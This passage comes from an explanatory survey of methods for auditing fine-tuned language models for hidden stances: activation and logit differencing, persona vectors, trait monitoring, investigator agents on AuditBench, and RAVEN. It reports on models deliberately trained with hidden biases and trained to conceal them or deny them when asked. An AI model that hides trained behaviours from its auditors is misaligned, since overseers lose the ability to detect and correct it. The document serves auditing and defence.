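Minder and colleagues gave results like these to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method also detected a preference for cats that one model had acquired from training only on sequences of numbers. "Cat" and "kitty" were among the top words for that model. Perplexity differencing had almost entirely missed a preference of this kind.

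These traces are unusually clear because the training sets were narrow. If every example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by keeping cake baking slightly active all the time. When Minder and colleagues added one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. In some models, the mixing also weakened what the fine-tuning taught. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

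The accounting company's activation differences would probably produce words like "pricing" and "cash flow", which reflect training the company already knows about. A changed opinion on prison sentences is a side effect of that training, and there is no particular reason for it to be active while the model reads a recipe. The method is more useful to an outside auditor who has both models but not the training file.

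In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used only the models' output scores (logits). At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they found the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counted how often each token made the list. This beat activation differences at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. They also tested a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of those beliefs.

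However, a token identifies the subject of a belief but not its content. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth on the list, but nobody could have worked out from it that the belief concerned penalties for one feature of Kotlin code. If "prison" turned up on the company's list, the company would know what to ask about but not what answer to expect. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the hidden beliefs was about colour words in Spanish answers. Newspaper articles on many areas of policy would therefore suit the company better than random web pages.

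### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses it to measure altruism in a Qwen model. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions not to, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep the set $S$ of pairs in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores less. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average activations over the two answers in pair $i$, the persona vector is

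$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(P_i - N_i)$$

To measure movement after fine-tuning, a tester runs both models on the same neutral prompts, averages the activations $\bar h$ of each, and calculates how far the average has moved along the vector:

$$m = \left(\bar h^{M_1} - \bar h^{M_0}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the original work showed these vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Adding a vector to a model's activations produced the associated behaviour, and subtracting the vector suppressed it.

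Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measured movement along seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to predict the share of misaligned answers from these movements. They tested the formula on 468 saved versions of the models, trained on three datasets not used in the fitting, and counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The formula missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

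Without that formula, the distance a model had moved was a poor predictor of how often it gave misaligned answers. Two versions of Llama had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless training on mathematics problems moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, but less far. Anyone who wants to predict stance shifts this way will first need a collection of fine-tuned copies whose shifts they have already measured by asking questions.

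Activations can also move while the answers stay the same. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with varying proportions of harmful answers, and activations along the trait directions rose steadily with the harmful share. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by only 1 percentage point if the model reasoned first, which is within the noise, but by 30 points with reasoning off. Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning off, so it isn't surprising that they matched the answers given without reasoning. A company that sees movement along these directions should test the model with reasoning on and off, especially if it might later turn reasoning off to save money.

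Finding a direction for an opinion in a model's activations requires contrasting text rather than contrasting personalities. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) extracts activations from left-leaning and right-leaning prompts, trains a simple classifier to separate them, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. The ideological signal was strongest in the middle layers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to infer a sentence's stance from the dot product of its activations with such a direction.

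To extract a direction for opinions on criminal justice, the company would need the model's weights and perhaps 150 replies for each side, as many readings per side as Nghiem and colleagues used for a trait. The opposing replies should answer the same questions and match in length and tone, or the direction may partly measure formality. The company should extract the direction from the starting model, then check that it correctly sorts replies to new questions in both models. This check is necessary because *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether findings from persona vectors still hold after fine-tuning.

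This only partly solves the problem of the fixed questionnaire, since someone still has to choose which opinion to check. A general left–right direction covers more topics, but it could show no change in a model that had moved left on the environment and right on crime. The political neurons described earlier have the same limitation.

### Agents that investigate a model

An AI agent can choose its own questions and follow up on odd answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained hidden behaviours into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. Two of the behaviours are close to political stances: scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and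 others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with one of these models and may use an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gives ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if a classifier marks any of them as correct. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. In the table, "generated prompts" means that another model wrote many varied inputs for the tool.

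| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply with set words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the generated prompts, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those.

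In one set of runs on a model that opposed AI regulation, an agent using ordinary chat uncovered the opinion in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that splits activations into recognisable features, the agent succeeded 8 times. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Generated prompts with set opening words uncovered it in 15 of 16 attempts, without access to activations.

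On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the best tool improved on ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points. The accounting assistant also learned from example replies, but it should be easier to investigate because nobody has trained it to hide anything.

The scoring is generous because it counts a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a success. A company that received those ten guesses wouldn't know which to believe. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time on the same benchmark. But the add-on tended to make models with no special training report behaviours they didn't have.

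The AuditBench investigator also has access only to the altered model, so it can't tell a new opinion from one that Llama always had. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that sends the same prompts to two models and starts by assuming they are identical. When the models were identical, it reported few differences. It was usually better than an agent with access to only one model at finding subtle changes, such as replies that were about 10% longer.

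But the agent did not detect that one model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. It correctly reported only that the model had become terse and had stopped identifying itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. Kempf and colleagues also missed the assumption when they compared that model's replies with the original's on 1,000 real user prompts, because it never appeared in the replies. Fine-tuning on a few hundred business answers will also change the length and layout of replies, and an agent without instructions about what to look for may report little else. The company could tell its agent to ignore style and examine only contested subjects.

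### RAVEN

RAVEN, a test from Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, flags a model that gives the same answer every time when other models disagree with it. They put 360 prompts on twelve sensitive topics to five models and collected six replies to each prompt. GPT-4o mini grouped replies that imply each other, so each group stands for one meaning. If $p_c$ is the share of replies in group $c$, the spread of meanings is the semantic entropy

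$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when all six replies mean the same thing. RAVEN considers only prompts on which $H$ is at most 0.3. A single dissenting reply gives 0.45, so in practice the model has to be unanimous. The suspicion score, from 0 to 100, is then

$$S = 0.4\,C + 0.6\,D$$

where $C$ is 100 for a unanimous model and $D$ measures how many of the other models disagree and how strongly. RAVEN reports scores of 85 or more.

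As a control, Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to be negative about a public figure, using 100 negative answers about that person and 100 mixed answers about other subjects. All four became negative, and RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the prompts about that person, with average scores from 86.5 to 91.7. The averages are high partly because they include only flagged prompts, which all score at least 85.

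The larger problem is that RAVEN also flagged unmodified models, on nine of the twelve topics and with scores from 85 to 100. An unmodified Llama 3.1 scored 85 for its negative view of the same public figure. These flags may point to real peculiarities. For instance, GPT-4o's answers were firm that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models' answers acknowledged trade-offs. But in a test of whether fine-tuning changed a model, these flags are false alarms, and the score can't distinguish them from planted stances. Min and colleagues present a flag only as a reason for further review.

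Running RAVEN on the starting model as well would remove flags that were there before fine-tuning, but the comparison would still miss most mild shifts. For example, if support for shorter sentences falls from five replies in six to four in six, RAVEN ignores both models' replies because neither set is unanimous. RAVEN also covers only the topics on its list.

### Confirming a lead

These methods all produce leads that the company still has to check. The table lists what each method requires and how to follow up on its leads.

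| Method | Access | What the tester learns | Follow-up with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Weights of both models | A subject, seldom a side | Contested questions on that subject |
| *Diff Mining* | All output scores of both models, with the same vocabulary | A list of words, without a side | Contested questions about those words |
| Persona vectors | Weights of both models | Movement on a trait or opinion chosen in advance | Open questions on it, with reasoning on and off |
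| Agent with one model | Chat; some tools need weights | Named behaviours, many of them wrong | The same questions to the starting model |
| Agent with two models | Chat with both | A named difference, often in style | Prompts the agent never used |
| RAVEN | Chat with the model and several others | A topic and an unusual answer, not a change | Reworded questions to both versions |

Before collecting new answers, the company should turn the lead into a directional prediction, such as "the fine-tuned model supports longer sentences more often". It should then put new questions to the starting model, the fine-tuned model and the neutral control, because the answers that produced the lead can't also confirm it. When Kaplan wrote new questions after the preliminary run described earlier, the fall in acceptable answers about self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12. If an agent supplies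 ten guesses, the company also has to correct for testing ten predictions.

Kempf and colleagues check each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. They report how often the behaviour appears in either model's reply and, when it does, how often it comes from the predicted model. One prediction was that a model trained on risky financial advice would give harmful advice. Harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and it came from the predicted model every time. A changed opinion on sentencing would probably appear even less often in conversations about accounts. The company therefore needs questions about sentencing to measure the shift, and a sample of ordinary customer requests to estimate how many customers will see it.
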